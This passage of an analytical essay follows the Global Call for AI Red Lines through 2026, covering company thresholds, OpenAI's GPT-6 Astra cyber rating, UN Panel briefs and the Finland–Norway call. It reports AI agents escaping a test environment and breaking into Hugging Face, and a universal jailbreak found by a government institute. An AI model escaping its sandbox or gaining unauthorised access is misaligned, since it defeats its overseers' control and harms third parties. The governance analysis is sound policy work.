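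All six appear in the London report, which gives the claim some support, but the number of categories seems to depend partly on who is writing the summary. The London report has seven domains because it combines manipulation with children's safety and adds two that the campaign leaves out, human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure. An annex divides the same material into eight. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a summary of the whole London event, names five clusters of risk and omits both loss of control and children's safety.

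The claim that participants arrived at these subjects independently is harder to defend. The Future Society ran the London session. AI Safety Connect, which signed the Global Call, co-hosted the Delhi event with IASEAI. It advertised its workshop under the same title as the London one and described it as building on the Global Call. The campaign's website lists Mark Nitzberg, IASEAI's interim executive director, as an organiser. Many participants had probably read the letter, which already mentions several of these subjects. The workshops show that experts who accept an invitation to discuss red lines find these subjects reasonable, which is useful for planning negotiations. But the results are not six independent findings, and they list subjects without yet setting thresholds.

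### Company-set lines and the cyber case

The organisers argue that companies have already begun to turn behaviour red lines into working rules through safety frameworks. These are companies' own published policies on which model capabilities trigger safeguards or a halt. But CeSIA's agenda calls the companies' lines "often weak and/or vague", and warns that a company can reinterpret its rule to allow the next model.

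It suggests starting with two rules on self-improvement, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI's line, as CeSIA quoted it in November 2025, was either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's was two years' worth of growth in effective training compute, at the 2018–2024 average rate, in a single year. These are roughly fivefold and twofold accelerations, so an AI that tripled the pace of progress might cross Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's, although the companies use such different measures that it would be hard to be sure.

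Cyber is a better test, because a model has now crossed a company's line. In their FAQ, the organisers quote OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the April 2025 version whose threshold the company was still applying in September 2026, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

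- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

This is not a red line by the campaign's definition, because OpenAI can continue once it has the right safeguards. OpenAI also decides itself whether those safeguards are good enough. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice even for the less dangerous tier, High.

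OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, was Critical. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. A wider pause followed a separate incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August.

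On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement.

Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on how the rule is read. By its own account, OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. But it was introducing new controls when it announced that the model might be Critical, so it could argue that the condition for a full halt was never met.

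The line did have some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and began monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company with no threshold might have taken these steps later or not at all.

OpenAI could also have decided that the threshold had not been reached. Its main evidence was that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it is debatable whether two targets count as "many". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. OpenAI cautiously decided that the threshold had been reached, but a competitor with the same results and a launch date to meet might have rated its model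 High instead.

Outside support for the rating came three months after the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute said these results supported a Critical rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack might be, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access.

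The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so its result confirms how dangerous the models could be, but not whether OpenAI's protections work. The decision to release depended on those protections. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection should catch some of the rest, but an attacker can try again. The institute found a universal jailbreak for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported.

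OpenAI can also change the rule. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it as models approached or reached its critical thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover more of the training process. Parts of the company's approach must now also satisfy Californian and EU rules, which OpenAI (2026) addressed in a separate document in May. But OpenAI can revise any promises that go beyond the law without anyone's permission. David Manheim, who supports red lines only if they have force behind them, compares drawing unenforceable ones to an old joke in which reservoir staff move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down when the water gets too low.

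By the summer of 2026, Segerie was making a demand similar to Habryka's. He complained that OpenAI had certified its own safeguards as "adequate" in July, and said it was time to write the red lines more clearly, along with the conditions for lifting a pause. The campaign's cyber example also needs clearer wording. It forbids only "uncontrolled release", and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with controls that OpenAI itself had judged sufficient.

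## What have governments done since the call?

As of 5 December 2026, governments have not agreed on international red lines for AI and do not appear to have started negotiating any. The closest they have come is a joint statement in September 2026, in which 22 leaders asked for testing, common standards and possibly a new international institution, but not for bans.

On the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers had suggested five steps towards an agreement. They described these as "complementary pathways", meaning that governments could miss one and still reach an agreement through another.

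| Proposed step | What happened by 5 December 2026 | Red lines |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition of willing states raises red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies | Finland and Norway gathered 22 leaders behind a different set of requests | Absent from the text |
| The UN Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The Panel published briefs on loss of control and on AI capacity | Not the subject of either |
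| States endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | States endorsed voluntary principles | Not adopted |
| The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva defines red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | The co-chairs published a summary | Discussed, but not among the points of convergence |
| A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | Apparently neither | Not adopted |

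### New Delhi and Geneva

The organisers wanted the Panel's brief to come before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, so that states could build on it there. But the Panel did not release its first work, a preliminary report, until 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), more than four months after the summit.

The organisers hoped that states at the New Delhi summit would turn the commitments companies made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds, which governments could then write into regulation and public procurement. The summit instead produced the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text adopted by 88 countries and international organisations (Fortune, 2026). *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, published by CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, describes voluntary principles under seven headings. The preamble, which NewsX reprinted, is mostly about sharing the benefits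 of AI. In July, the organisers' list of what had happened since the call's launch included their own workshop in Delhi but no endorsement of red lines by the summit.

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. This was a change for the United States, which had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier, but the voluntary principles required little of it.

The UN Global Dialogue, the UN's forum on AI governance for all member states, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It was the widest audience yet for the idea of red lines, and several speakers took it up. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red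 lines as one of his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Panellists wanted human rights built into AI systems as "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", in the words of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

Civil society groups went further and asked for specific bans in the co-chairs' summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. Most resemble the campaign's examples.

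The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence", and red lines were not among them. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Human rights and the protection of children come closest to a red line, but the co-chairs wrote only that rights and children's safety "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", which would let a company consider a risk and then go ahead.

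The summary records what two ambassadors observed and does not bind the 163 delegations, so even a paragraph on red lines would have had limited force. The next session is on 3–4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is four months after the letter's deadline.

The organisers' plan for Geneva also could not cover nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons, two of the campaign's examples. They could have foreseen this, because the General Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters when it created them on 26 August 2025, almost four weeks before the letter came out. States can discuss military AI elsewhere, and the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, but the proposed timetable had no step for doing so.

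### What the Scientific Panel published

The Panel has 40 members, and both co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, signed the Global Call. However, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members could probably assess whether a proposed threshold is measurable, but they could not recommend that governments ban whatever lies beyond it.

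In July the Panel named several subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. It did not list red lines, though it left room for other subjects.

The preliminary report contains findings that treaty drafters could use. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about their effects in practice. It also judged that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the size of the resulting risk from non-state groups remains poorly understood. This uncertainty complicates a red line on weapons of mass destruction, because drafters would have to set a limit on how much AI can help before scientists know how much risk a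 given amount of help adds.

The first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. It dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, could pursue that goal, and worked in a setting that did not stop it. He said all three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory. The Panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

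The brief defines loss of control, and governments would need such a definition to ban systems that people cannot shut down. However, the remedies the Panel pointed to were incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation, medicine or cybersecurity already use. It added that these may not be enough for more capable agents. The UN's announcement mentions no prohibitions.

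In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel had treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. They feared that this would turn company misconduct into a technical problem and push aside ordinary legal liability. The objection is reasonable, though the Panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It is also weaker against behaviour red lines than against the brief, since a regulator could punish a developer for crossing one without first deciding whether the model or the management was at fault.

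The Panel's later brief on capacity-building, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed on 20 November, is further from the campaign's concerns. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that systems that work well in English may work badly for speakers of other languages. These issues probably matter more to many of the governments in Geneva than what a few American and Chinese companies should be forbidden to build.

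### The United States and China

Those companies are why an agreement needs the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

The US government has rejected the premise of the letter. On 24 September 2025, two days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". President Trump repeated this rejection in September 2026. That position would be hard to reconcile with the organisers' proposed verification body or a treaty with an independent overseer.

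The government has also resisted limits that a company set for itself. In early 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War and refused to lift its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The campaign lists both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons among its examples of use red lines.

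There are some signs that the United States might accept an agreement on AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The system would check on biologists rather than on AI, but the proposal suggests that Trump does not object to verification as such. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the organisers. A bilateral deal would avoid the international bodies that Kratsios objected to.

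The organisers overstate political support when they list Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". If Vance has voiced such support, it has not become US policy. The list, which appears in an account of events since the launch, also includes Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

China's stated position is much closer to the campaign's. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government wrote that AI should always remain under human control, and it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal is a list of prohibitions, and China puts as much weight on access to the technology as on its dangers. A government can support a UN institution and still refuse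 to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' models, so China's response to a draft text on verification would be a better test of its position.

China was not among the countries that launched the Finland–Norway call in September 2026, though its leaders could have agreed with much of it. The Finnish announcement does not mention China, so it is unclear whether China was invited. China may have been absent because it prefers a process that starts with all UN members, as its 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" in AI.

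### The Finland–Norway call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, a day before the letter's first anniversary and less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

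The 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most are serving heads of state or government, which the Global Call never had:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Norway, Finland (both president and prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia
- **Rest of Europe:** Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova and the European Commission
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates
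- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Canada and Australia

The leaders left the statement open for others to endorse. At launch, nobody had signed for the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan or any Latin American country. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries represented. The coalition was broad, but these absences left it with little direct authority over the companies that build frontier AI. Its members still have influence as markets, especially if the European Commission can turn the requests into rules for anyone who sells AI in the EU.

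The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

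The first request leaves a gap because the leaders do not say that they will pass a law making testing mandatory. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can require that company's competitors to test theirs.

The third request, to UN member states, is the most ambitious. It asks them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Stubb went further than the agreed text in the launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he encouraged states to take steps to create such institutions.

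The institution resembles the technical body that the Global Call's organisers want, but its role would be weaker. The organisers' body would itself check whether companies and countries comply. An institution that "enables" verification might also do this, or it might only publish methods for others to use.

The greater difference is that a red line requires a developer to stop at the threshold, while the Finland–Norway proposal would have governments meet. They might then agree on a ban, extra safeguards, or nothing. The leaders don't say what the thresholds are, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or whether the developer would have to wait for the meeting. The last point matters because OpenAI released Astra only two days after confirming its Critical rating, and diplomats could hardly have met in that time.

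The leaders state one general principle, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The campaign's example on shutting systems down has a similar aim. But the text contains no ban or deadline, and it does not mention nuclear weapons, mass surveillance or impersonation. Støre came closer to a limit when he said in the announcement that frontier development must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it.

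Vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign. A government that wants red lines can read the third request as a first step towards them, and one that dislikes bans can read it as a plan for better testing. Critics also complained that the Global Call was vague, but this statement's signatories run governments, so they can settle the details themselves if they want to.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. The organisers say they engaged diplomats from over twenty countries, and that their workshops drew representatives from the EU, Singapore, Canada and Denmark, all of which signed at launch. But representatives from the UK, Brazil, India and Japan also attended, and those countries did not sign at launch. The summer's security incidents, which the leaders cite in their text, are at least as good an explanation for the signings.

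The other forums in the organisers' first step have produced less. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, G7 discussions under France's presidency led to commitments on child safety, including coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These commitments overlap with one of the campaign's examples. The G20 was never a promising route in 2026 because the United States held the presidency.

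### Other appeals in autumn 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for AI red lines on 7 September, two weeks before the Finland–Norway statement. Türk and Guterres have both used the campaign's term "red lines", which the 22 leaders avoided. UN officials can put a subject on the agenda but cannot commit member states to anything.

On 24 September, CeSIA and The Future Society, which manage the Global Call, published a statement with AI Safety Connect that makes a limit on recursive self-improvement the top priority. The 2025 letter had named no red line, and the campaign's website had covered self-improvement and self-replication in a single example, which allowed self-improvement with human authorisation. The new statement gave governments a more definite proposal to accept or reject, but participants in the London workshop had expected this limit to look arbitrary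 wherever governments drew it.

In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for a framework on AI within a year. That would move the target to late 2027, almost a year past the letter's deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham, too, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which makes it a better place to win them over than the Finland–Norway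 coalition. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact.
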